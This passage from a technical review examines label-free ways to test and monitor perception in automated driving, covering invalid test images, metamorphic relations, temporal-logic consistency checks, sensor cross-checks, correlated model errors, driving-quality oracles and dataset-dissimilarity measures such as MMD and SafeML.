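Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people judge images from five test generators, which alter a labelled image until a classifier's answer no longer agrees with the label. For photographs of house numbers, people could still read a digit in most of the images, but on average only 38% of those still showed the original digit. With one generator, Sinvad, 90% of the images were readable, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Images that changed digit are not evidence of a fault in the classifier, because the test compared its answer with a label that was no longer correct. Photographs of everyday objects still matched their original label more often, at 83% to 100% depending on the generator.

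*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to change an image's caption, for example from "cloudy" to "snowy", and an image generator to redraw the scene to match. Human judges found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen pictures of everyday objects had kept their label, but only 82.7% of the pictures that a classifier got wrong had done so. The arithmetic above predicts that bad edits will be more common among the failures, but these two figures are hard to reconcile. The classifier got 53% of all the generated pictures wrong, so if 17.3% of those were invalid, at least 9% of the whole collection would be invalid, rather than the 0.3% found in the random sample. Either one of the samples was unrepresentative or the judges applied different standards.

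For driving scenes, the judges found that the generator preserved the vehicles in every usable image and the road in 98.9%. They found that it preserved pedestrians in 11 of 13 images (84.6%). Thirteen images are far too few for a reliable rate, but losing pedestrians is a serious fault in such a tool. The same paper reports 34% more misclassifications of pedestrians on the altered images than on the originals, and some of that increase may be due to the generator erasing or distorting people.

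It helps to choose the transformations by hand. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) excluded rotation, shear, reflection and some generated styles because they can distort a scene so much that even a human could not choose a sensible driving command.

Automatic filters can also remove some of the bad images. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares the shape of the road before and after the edit. Of 87 image pairs on which people agreed on a verdict, the filter accepted 51, including 3 that people rejected, and discarded 36, including 16 that people accepted. That balance is sensible for testing lane keeping, but a filter that compares only the road won't detect a missing pedestrian. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini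 and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of image similarity in a classifier that refers uncertain cases to a person. The classifier's average accuracy was 97% on photographs of power-grid equipment and everyday objects.

In one image from an industrial partner, the artificial snow is so thick that even an expert could not spot a fault in the equipment, which makes the test invalid. Discarding unreadable images is harder to justify for driving, because a pedestrian hidden by real snow is still in the road. It prevents false alarms, but it also removes the worst weather from the test, and in that weather a car should at least slow down.

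### Relations taken from traffic rules

Writing relations by hand takes expertise, and most studies use only a few. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to derive relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Each relation specifies a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected behaviour. For example, if the car approaches an intersection and the tool adds a red light, the car should slow down. Three models propose relations for each rule, and a consistency check selects one. A vision-language model then describes a real driving clip, the system finds a relation that suits it, and image and video generators produce the altered clip.

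Three specialists in metamorphic testing agreed that the relation matched the traffic rule in 93.3% of German and 94.4% of Californian cases. One of them objected to a relation under which adding a 50 km/h sign should make the car slow down, because a car already travelling at 40 km/h has no reason to slow down. AutoMT is meant to avoid this problem by matching relations to suitable clips.

The pictures were weaker, with only 40.7% of the German follow-up clips and 47.9% of the Californian ones passing automatic validity checks. For nine relations that earlier researchers had written by hand, the rates were 50.4% and 38.8%. The most common failure was that the requested change was not visible in the image. Liang and colleagues ran the clips through six driving networks they had trained to predict speed and steering. The table shows the share of follow-up clips that violated the relation.

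| Network | AutoMT, Germany | AutoMT, California | By hand, Germany | By hand, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | 19.1% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Epoch | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| ResNet101 | 25.7% | 21.7% | 11.4% | 15.7% |
| VGG16 | 27.8% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 15.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | 16.7% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| CNN3D | 18.2% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 8.9% |

AutoMT produced more violations than the hand-written relations for every network in both regions, but this alone doesn't show that it found more faults, because worse pictures or mistaken rules would have the same effect. In a more informative study, 15 licensed drivers judged 118 pairs of clips that had passed the validity checks. They rated the realism of the altered clips at 3.61 out of 5 on average. Their judgement of the network's behaviour agreed with AutoMT's verdict in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected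 by chance given how often each side saw a violation. The drivers saw nothing wrong in a third of the cases that AutoMT flagged and objected to a third of those it passed. They are also a noisy oracle, since agreement among them was only fair, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some disputes are about whether the test's rule is correct. When AutoMT added a red light, one network slowed down and passed the test, but drivers expected it to stop. When AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed, the test reported a violation, but the drivers disagreed. Researchers also disagree about snow. DeepRoad expects the same steering angle, AutoMT expects a lower speed, and Baresi and colleagues excluded changes of this kind in 2024 because a slippery road may call for a different steering angle. Testing a pedestrian detector avoids this dispute because snow does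 not change where people are standing.

Violations can also guide the search for new tests. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) run each simulated scene with and without errors in the car's perceived surroundings, and use the comparison to choose which scenes to vary next. In a simple simulator with a rule-based driver, this raised failures per 100 scenes from 14 to 52 on a highway but lowered them from 58 to 52 at a roundabout.

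### Relations as a warning of a crash

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) tests whether violations predict crashes. The digital twin is a virtual copy of the driving system and its surroundings. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, changes the background, adds snow or narrows the lane, and a violation occurs when the system's output moves outside a set tolerance. The snow relation did best on recorded crashes from the Udacity simulator. Its violations predicted 141 of 196 crashes with a precision of 0.66, while the best precision among the older methods compared was 0.37.

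That comparison is misleading because the new method was tested on only 480 crash-free cases, while DeepRoad, one of the older methods, was tested on 3,901. The snow relation raised a false alarm in 15% of its crash-free cases, compared with 6.4% for DeepRoad. At 15%, it would raise about 585 false alarms on 3,901 such cases, and its precision would fall to 0.19. It did catch many more crashes than DeepRoad, which caught 44.

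A car can also check a relation while driving, because the check needs no label. It runs its model on the current frame and on an altered copy, then compares the outputs. Ayerdi and colleagues developed MarMot in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a runtime monitor that uses driving-specific relations to detect anomalies inside and outside the system. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed two earlier methods, SelfOracle and MC Dropout, in simulated and real-world settings. Their own image generator needs too much computing power to run in real time, so a car would need changes that take less computation, such as a shift in brightness. On a rainy night, such a check could flag a pedestrian detected in only one of the two images, but not one missed in both.

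## Checks from physics, other sensors, other models and safe driving

A car can check its perception against a second output without altering the frame. Its camera captures another frame a thirtieth of a second later, its lidar and radar scan the same street, and a second model or a passing vehicle may detect the same pedestrian. Any of these outputs may also be wrong, so none replaces a reference label, but a contradiction between them usually means an error somewhere.

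### What cannot happen between two frames

If a detector reports a cyclist in one frame, nobody in the next and the cyclist again in the third, it has almost certainly made an error, because cyclists don't disappear for a thirtieth of a second. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) proposes writing rules to catch such errors in Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), a formal language for statements about detected objects over time. A computer can check these rules against a detector's output without labels.

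Some of the same researchers later worked on *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues, 2023), which uses this rule: if the detector reports a person with a confidence of at least 0.3, its confidence in the same person must stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. In TQTL, the rule is

□(x. ∀id@x, (C(x, id) = Pedestrian ∧ P(x, id) ≥ 0.3) → □(y. (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 4) → (C(y, id) = Pedestrian ∧ P(y, id) > 0.25))).

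The box □ means "in every frame from here on". The prefix "x." stores the current frame number as x, and ∀id@x means "for every object detected in frame x". C and P are the class and confidence that the detector assigns to the object, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

The formula also gives each clip a score. For the condition P > 0.25, each frame scores P − 0.25, and the clip's score is that of its worst frame. If the detector's lowest confidence in a pedestrian is 0.53, the clip scores 0.28. If the detector loses the pedestrian altogether, the confidence is zero and the clip scores −0.25.

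Mallick and colleagues tested two detectors on ten YouTube dashcam clips, four in fog and six at night, each showing a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. The standard YOLO detector's output violated the rule in all four foggy clips and two of the night clips. The output of IA-YOLO, which adjusts the image with filters before detection, never violated it. Each violation scored exactly −0.25, which suggests that YOLO stopped detecting the pedestrian altogether rather than becoming slightly less confident.

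Nobody labelled these clips, but someone chose clips with a pedestrian in view. This selection matters because a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rule.

In the 2019 tests, YOLO and another detector, SqueezeDet, processed raw driving videos. According to the University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering, the most common violations were missed and misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common. One detector classified a cyclist seen from behind as a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line.

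Inconsistent classification can be dangerous. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the software could not predict her path because it did not classify her consistently.

The choice of rule also affects whether a perception system's output passes the check. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* gives a strict rule under which a cyclist must remain a cyclist for the next five frames, and a relaxed one that also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. The relaxed rule makes sense if the car would brake for either, but less sense if the car has to predict where the person will go.

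These rules also need to identify the same object from one frame to the next. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on the method, calls this a necessary assumption. In practice, a program called a tracker links boxes across frames and gives each object a number. If the tracker renumbers a pedestrian halfway across the road, the rule reports a disappearance even though the detector found the person in every frame.

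*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks such rules while the car is driving. One rule requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian half a metre wide would have to move sideways at more than 10 metres per second to break it. However, boxes also move when the car turns. If the camera's 1,920 pixels cover 60 degrees and the car turns at 30 degrees a second, the whole image shifts by about 32 pixels per frame, so a pedestrian 40 pixels wide can break the rule while standing still.

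In simulation, each check took about 0.6 milliseconds with ten objects in view, which is fast enough for a 33-millisecond frame. That was about thirty times as long as with five objects, so the check could be too slow at a crowded crossing.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues extend the logic to spatial rules, such as requiring every three-dimensional box to contain at least one lidar point. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) converts the current image and a set of example images into lists of numbers and checks how far apart the lists are over time, without using detected objects. A tester can therefore specify a condition such as "object not grasped" with pictures.

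Passing a consistency rule is weak evidence of correctness. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on traffic-sign recognition, points out that a system that always gives a sign the same wrong label scores 100% on consistency. The paper's system skips some frames to save computation and copies the previous labels onto them, which makes its output more consistent but not more accurate. If the detector never finds a person in a dark coat in the company's rainy-night frames, a rule against objects suddenly disappearing won't catch the error.

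### Comparing sensors

A lidar detector has a better chance of finding that person, because lidar supplies its own light. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) compares the two detectors with a short function that counts the lidar detector's boxes that no camera box overlaps. If the lidar detector returns boxes for five people and the camera detector finds three of them, the function returns 2. A tester could easily extend it to count people found only by the camera detector, but comparing the two detectors can't reveal people that both miss.

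A mismatch between detectors doesn't show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) combines many checks in a diagnostic graph, which links each check to the components it tests. If the camera's output conflicts with the lidar's and the radar's, and those two agree, a camera fault explains all three results. The same error in both lidar and radar would explain them too, so the diagnosis assumes that few components fail at once. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) describes checks that can point to a single sensor. An underexposed image suggests a camera fault, and a lidar scan with many points in exactly the same place suggests a lidar fault.

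### Why agreement is weak evidence

The same reasoning applies to two models that use the same camera, and Kang and colleagues used a related comparison to find missing labels. How much their agreement proves depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone is on a crossing, and each is wrong on a share e of inputs. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Both are wrong on a share

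p = e² + ρe(1 − e).

With e = 5%, this gives 0.25% if the errors are independent and about 2.6% if their correlation is 0.5, which is about ten times as high. The table shows what a tester would find on 10,000 inputs.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Models disagree | First model's errors revealed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 950 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 713 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 263 | 475 | 48% |
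| 0.9 | 453 | 95 | 10% |

Without labels, the tester sees only the number of disagreements, which falls as the models' errors become more correlated. When it falls from 950 to 475 this way, both models are as inaccurate as before and share ten times as many errors, yet the drop looks like an improvement.

Errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose 90% of frames are easy and 10% are hard, and each model is wrong on 1% of the easy frames and 41% of the hard ones. Each model's overall error rate is again 5%. Even if the two models fail independently within each group, both are wrong on 1.7% of all frames, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.3. If rain raised the share of hard frames to 40%, both would be wrong on 6.7%, although neither model had changed.

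Training two detectors on the same data probably makes their errors more correlated. Penquitt and colleagues' results suggest that detectors learn the systematic errors in their labels, so two detectors trained on the same labels may well miss the same people.

Tests of image classifiers also suggest that models share errors, but don't give a correlation for any pair. All four of Liem and Panichella's classifiers missed the official label for 2,269 of 50,000 photographs. Such classifiers typically leave the label out of their top five answers for at most about one photograph in ten. If their errors were independent, all four would miss it for about five photographs. Some of the excess, possibly much of it, comes from wrong labels, which count against every model.

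A company can measure the correlation between its detectors only on labelled frames. A correlation measured by day may not hold on rainy nights, for which the company has no labels.

If the errors really were independent, the comparison would be very useful. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same method works for pedestrians. In the rainy-night example, the camera detector found 17,100 people. Suppose a lidar detector finds 19,950 and the two have 11,970 in common, ignoring false detections. The estimated total is

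17,100 × 19,950 / 11,970 = 28,500,

so the camera detector missed 11,400. This would settle whether the streets were empty or the detector was missing people. But if the two detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would have about 15,170 people in common. The estimated total would fall to about 22,500, and the estimated number of misses to about 5,400, less than half the true figure. Heavy rain, which scatters lidar pulses and blurs camera images, could easily cause such a correlation.

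### Vehicles that pool their observations

A van may hide a pedestrian from one car while another vehicle has a clear view. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vehicles share yes-or-no statements, such as "there is a pedestrian on the crossing", and give more weight to the best-placed vehicles. The method ranks vehicles by measures such as how much of the crossing each one can see and how large the pedestrian appears in its image. Under the paper's two-expert rule, a vehicle changes its answer only if two higher-ranked vehicles contradict it.

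In an example with five vehicles at a junction, three detect the pedestrian and two do not. One of those two has no pixels of the pedestrian in its image. The two-expert rule corrects both vehicles. In a simulation of 20 vehicles in 100 random configurations, 52.7% of the individual answers were wrong. The two-expert rule corrected errors amounting to 50.8% and introduced new ones amounting to 2%. Majority voting corrected only 8% and introduced far more errors than it removed.

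The comparison is unfair to majority voting, because the average vehicle was less accurate than a coin toss. In a group with individual error rates of at most 22%, majority voting did better than the two-expert rule. The simulation also made higher-ranked vehicles more accurate and generated errors at random, rather than making vehicles fail on the same pedestrian. It therefore doesn't test the main weakness of the two-expert rule, which is that the whole group adopts an error if the two best-placed vehicles share it. Different viewpoints help when a van hides a pedestrian from some of the vehicles, but they help less when the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat and all the vehicles run the same detector.

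### Judging the drive

A tester can also ignore the detections and judge how the car drives. The simplest such oracle is whether the car crashes, but this misses unsafe driving that doesn't end in a crash. In 1,000 simulated tests reported by the Toyota Research Institute of North America, 19 had no accident but broke a set of rules on safe distances.

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, looked for finer measures of driving quality. They collected 126 metrics from research on human drivers, such as the variation in steering angle, and kept 26 that they could measure in the Udacity simulator. They asked 63 people to rate short videos of a simulated car. The car's average distance from the lane centre correlated most strongly with the ratings (−0.64), while its maximum speed, which the simulator caps, did not correlate significantly.

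To turn metrics into an oracle, the study set a limit for each one and raised an alarm if the car exceeded any limit on a section of road. The limits were chosen so that DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images, rarely triggered an alarm, while deliberately damaged copies of it triggered as many as possible. The study then applied the same limits to Chauffeur, another steering network, and to 33 damaged copies of it, leaving out copies that crashed or crossed a line.

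An oracle with seven metrics detected 24 of the 33 damaged copies (73%) and raised no false alarms on the original Chauffeur. Another, with only two metrics, detected all 33 but raised false alarms on 7% of the road sections. However, a copy counted as detected if it triggered an alarm on at least one section, so the undamaged network would also have counted as detected. The limits need careful tuning, since the seven-metric oracle raised false alarms on 39% of sections at a different setting. The simulated road had no other cars or pedestrians, so the metrics measure only lane keeping.

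Some newer driving models describe their reasoning in words before choosing a path, so testers can check whether the two agree. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), human annotators found that the path contradicted the stated reasoning in 7 of 9 unsafe cases and in 19 of 91 safe ones. Flagging every contradiction would catch most of the unsafe paths, but only about a quarter of the flagged paths would be unsafe. In the other two unsafe cases the reasoning and the path agreed, as one would expect if both followed from the same perception error.

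A safe drive can hide a perception error. The detector may miss a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, or miss somebody on the crossing when the car is already stopping for a red light. The error has no effect on that drive, but the same detector may miss the same kind of person in a more dangerous situation. Driving-level oracles therefore need many varied scenes, including ones in which missing a pedestrian would lead to a collision.

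Low prediction error doesn't guarantee good driving. Jahangirova and colleagues cite work by Codevilla and colleagues, which found that two models with similar prediction errors can differ substantially in how well they drive.

### Working out which perception errors matter

Some perception errors are harmless because they leave the car enough room to stop. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 31 metres to stop. If its detector misses a pedestrian at 80 metres but finds the same person reliably from 50 metres on, the car can still stop in time. The stopping distance therefore sets the minimum range at which the detector must reliably find pedestrians.

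*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this formally for an aircraft that taxis using a camera. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line and its angle to that line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

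The method, called assume-guarantee verification, leaves the camera and the network out of the analysis because nobody can model them precisely. It represents the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states. The researchers first confirm that the system is safe if every estimate is right. They then allow any estimate at any time, and an algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead to them. Ruling out those estimates gives the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that still keeps the aircraft safe.

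The coarsest version of the model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (turned left, straight and turned right), so there are nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft is on the right and has turned right. Only a left turn keeps it safe. The controller turns left if the estimate is correct, but it also turns left if the network outputs "centre, turned right" or "right, straight", so those two errors are harmless.

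The researchers measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. If position and heading errors are independent, as their model assumes, the measurements imply that the estimate in this state is fully correct only 31% of the time but leads to the safe command 74% of the time. A comparison with reference labels would therefore fail 69% of such frames, although only 26% lead to an unsafe command.

A test of this kind still requires the aircraft's true position. The researchers therefore derive a stricter condition that needs no labels because it refers only to the sequence of estimates. A runtime monitor can stop the system if the estimates violate this condition. This keeps the modelled aircraft safe however wrong the network is, but the probability of an interruption approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer. That probability rises much more slowly with a more accurate network.

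The guarantee also depends on how well the model represents the real controller and aircraft. TaxiNet outputs only two numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that more complex systems can have too many states to analyse. A pedestrian detector can return a list of any length, and a model of the street would have to include where each person might walk next.

*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* calculates the probability that a vehicle will meet a safety requirement, rather than guaranteeing that it will. The calculation combines a model of the vehicle and its surroundings with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the object detector mistakes one thing for another. Filling in that table for rainy nights still requires labelled frames.

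## How the distance between two datasets is measured

The company can also compare its 10,000 rainy-night frames with the images it used to train the detector. This requires no labels because the comparison uses only the inputs. The result is a dataset dissimilarity, a number that measures how far one dataset is from another. If the number is large, the daytime test scores may no longer apply, but working out how much accuracy the detector has lost takes further steps.

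### From pixels to feature vectors

Comparing images pixel by pixel is misleading. If a camera moves slightly in front of a fence, light and dark pixels swap places although the scene is the same. Erasing a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high from a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels changes 0.2% of the pixels. Slightly dimming the frame changes nearly all of them but may not affect the detector.

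Traffic signs are an easier case because each sign fills its image. In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues worked with images of German signs measuring 30 by 30 pixels. Their classifier had misread 15 of 450 test images of the 60 km/h sign. They compared the misread images with the training images one pixel and one colour at a time, and found the largest differences in the middle of the sign. An earlier version of the method had also picked out the background, so they estimated how often chance alone would produce each difference and kept only those with a probability below 5%. But 900 pixels and three colours give 2,700 comparisons, so about 135 would pass this filter even if the two sets did not differ. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs images aligned pixel by pixel, and suggest using the network's middle layers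 instead.

Nobody can align two street scenes in this way, so researchers usually run each image through a neural network and record the activations, the numbers that chosen neurons output. Neurons in the later layers tend to respond to a pattern such as a wheel or a pair of legs wherever it appears in the image. The recorded numbers form the image's feature vector, which can be treated as a point. Each dataset is then a cloud of points, and researchers measure how far apart the two clouds are.

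A network can have many thousands of neurons, and many of them respond to the same things. Principal component analysis shortens the vectors by finding the directions in which the training data vary most and describing each image by its position along them. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (Fraunhofer IESE, 2024) kept enough components to account for 85% of the variance. Shortening the vectors saves a lot of computation but can discard useful information. If every training image shows dry weather, a neuron that responds to raindrops on the lens hardly varies in the training data, so the analysis may drop it.

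### Comparing whole clouds

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of images within each dataset with their similarity across the two. A function called a kernel turns two feature vectors into a similarity score. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by s. If x and x′ are training images and y and y′ are new ones, then

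MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over all pairs. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, describe the same quantity as the largest difference between a function's average on one dataset and its average on the other, over a set of permitted functions, hence the name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They add that it reflects differences in spread as well as in the mean.

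Suppose there is only one feature, s is 1, every training image has the value 0 and every new image has the value 1. The similarity is 1 within each dataset and 0.61 across them, so MMD² is 0.79. MMD² rises to 1.98 if the new images have the value 3, and to 2.00 if they have the value 10. With this kernel, MMD detects small shifts well but hardly distinguishes a large shift from a huge one. A larger s extends the range of shifts that MMD can distinguish but makes it less sensitive to small ones.

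The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It then treats both clouds as normal distributions (bell curves):

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this becomes

F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

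If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, F is 1 + 1 = 2. F is the square of the distance, but researchers usually report it without taking the square root.

A bell curve can describe a feature poorly. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the frames and +1 in the other half, perhaps because it responds to headlights. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so F is zero between this feature and one that follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, but MMD would detect the difference.

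Small samples also inflate F. If two samples of 50 images come from the same street and have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the means alone contribute about 4 to F, although nothing has changed. A real shift of 0.2 standard deviations in every feature would contribute the same amount. A tester therefore needs a baseline, which is the value of F between two samples of familiar data. *Evaluating the robustness of ML models to out-of-distribution data through similarity analysis* expresses the Fréchet distance and a form of MMD relative to such a baseline.

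### Comparing one feature at a time

SafeML, a family of methods for monitoring classifiers, avoids the bell curve by comparing cumulative distributions. For one feature, let F(x) now be the share of training images with a value of at most x, and G(x) the same share for the new images. Three of the distances it uses are

Kolmogorov–Smirnov = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

Kuiper = max(F(x) − G(x)) + max(G(x) − F(x)),

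Wasserstein = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

The first is the largest gap between the two curves, the second is the sum of the largest gap in each direction, and the third is the area between the curves. The table shows the three distances between two training images, with feature values of 4 and 5, and each of three possible pairs of new images.

| Distance | New values 1 and 8 | New values 14 and 15 | New values 104 and 105 |
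|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Kuiper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 3 | 10 | 100 |

In the first pair only the spread has changed. Aslansefat and colleagues point out that the Kuiper distance detects this better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Once the two sets no longer overlap, moving them further apart increases the Wasserstein distance but neither of these two. SafeML also uses the Cramér–von Mises distance, which adds up squared gaps, and the Anderson–Darling distance, which gives more weight to unusually high and low values.

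The first paper, *SafeML* (2020), sets out a procedure in two phases. Before deployment, developers store the distribution of each feature for each class. In operation, the system collects a batch of inputs, sorts them by the class the classifier assigned, and compares each class with its stored distributions. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's answers. If it is large, the system uses an alternative or calls in a person. The early tests used records of network attacks and artificial datasets with two features.

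Sorting inputs by the classifier's answers works less well for detection than for classification. If a classifier mistakes 60 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs, SafeML compares them with the stored 80 km/h signs and should report a large distance. But if a detector misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian never enters the "pedestrian" class and is left out of the comparison.

Comparing features separately also ignores how they combine. Suppose two features are each 0 in half of the images in both datasets and 1 in the rest, but are always equal in the training data and always opposite in the new data. Each feature has the same distribution in both datasets, so every distance in the table is zero, even though no new image has the same pair of values as any training image.

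In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues could completely separate batches of correctly and incorrectly classified traffic signs when they used features from a network's last layer instead of pixels. The test was easy because most of the errors came from one type of sign that they had removed from the training data. They removed it because their classifier was so accurate (99.73%) that it otherwise made too few errors to study.

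Fraunhofer IESE applied SafeML to person detection, using a YOLO detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It converted the distance into a score between 0 and 1 and used street scenes from Cityscapes as unfamiliar data. Ten batches of COCO images scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and ten batches from Cityscapes scored between 0.43 and 0.47. In a similar test with a traffic-sign classifier, pictures of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. It makes sense that Cityscapes scored lower than the house numbers, since it at least contains people. The scores show that COCO and Cityscapes differ, but they don't show whether the detector misses more people in Cityscapes.

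*Visual DNA* (Ramtoula, 2023) also treats neurons separately, representing a dataset by a histogram of each neuron's values. The histograms for 70,000 photographs of faces take up 14.8 megabytes, compared with 89.1 gigabytes for the photographs, so a car could store a summary of its training data. As few as 400 images can be enough for a representative summary.

### Measures based on neurons and anomalies

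Researchers at the defence and aerospace company Thales have developed dissimilarity measures for a somewhat different purpose, to judge how demanding a test was. *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification* (White, Hond and Asgari, 2020) introduced a measure of the difference between training and test data. The paper proposed that a system requirement could specify how performance may change as this difference grows, which is more informative than requiring a single score.

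In 2021, Hond and colleagues proposed a measure based on the outputs of individual neurons. It extends ideas from DeepGauge, a 2018 method for assessing how thoroughly tests exercise a network. DeepGauge records the range of values that each neuron outputs on the training data, divides that range into sections and checks which sections the test data reach. If a neuron's output was always between 0 and 5 in training and is 7 on a new image, the image has activated the network in a way the training data did not. Hond and colleagues also examined whether MMD could serve the same purpose.

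Incorvaia, Hond and Asgari (2024) present the most recent measures in this series in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Model Performance via Anomaly-Based Dataset Dissimilarity Measures*. They first run a dataset through a network and record the activations of a fixed set of neurons. Principal component analysis then shortens the resulting vectors and removes linear correlations between their entries. The correlations must be removed because the next step scores each component separately. If ten neurons all responded to brightness, one unusually dark image would otherwise count as unusual ten times.

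The scoring method, the histogram-based outlier score, checks how common each of an image's values is. In its basic form the score is

A(x) = log(1/h₁(x₁)) + … + log(1/h_d(x_d)),

where d is the number of components and h_j(x_j) is the height of the histogram bar into which the image's j-th value falls. Suppose there are two components and the heights are shares of the training images. An image whose values both fall into bars holding 40% of the training images scores 0.92 + 0.92, or 1.83 before rounding. If its second value falls into a bar holding only 1%, it scores 0.92 + 4.61, or 5.52.

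Finally, the method combines the scores of all the images into one number for the dataset. If that number is a plain average, it can hide a minority of strange images. For example, if 90% of the images score 1.83 and 10% score 5.52, the average is only 2.20.

Incorvaia and colleagues tested four variants, PM0 to PM3, on handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects. They rotated, blurred or brightened the images or added noise, making each change progressively stronger, and checked whether the measured dissimilarity rose each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the strength of the change and the dissimilarity. The correlation is 1 if dissimilarity always rises with strength, about 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if dissimilarity always falls. PM0 and PM1 have two sets of results, and PM2 and PM3 have three.

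| Variant | Rotation | Blur | Noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM0 | 1.00, 0.83 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.32, 1.00 |
| PM1 | −0.03, −0.60 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.66 | −0.06, 1.00 |
| PM2 | 1.00, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.83, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.94, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| PM3 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.94 | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00 |

PM2 is the most consistent, never falling below 0.83. PM1 fails on rotation in both sets, and the later accuracy-prediction tests omit it. PM0 ranks brightness changes perfectly in one set and poorly in the other, so a variant that works in one set-up may not work in another.

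Most of these values are consistent with testing each change at six strengths. If so, 0.94 means that one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. A random order would reach 0.60 or more about one time in eight, so the middling values are weak evidence. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a given dissimilarity means the same thing for blur as for brightness, which matters for rainy nights, where both change.

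The company can run this kind of check itself before it relies on a measure. The check requires only the company's daytime images, which can be unlabeled, and a program that darkens or blurs them by known amounts.

### Rebuilding the image

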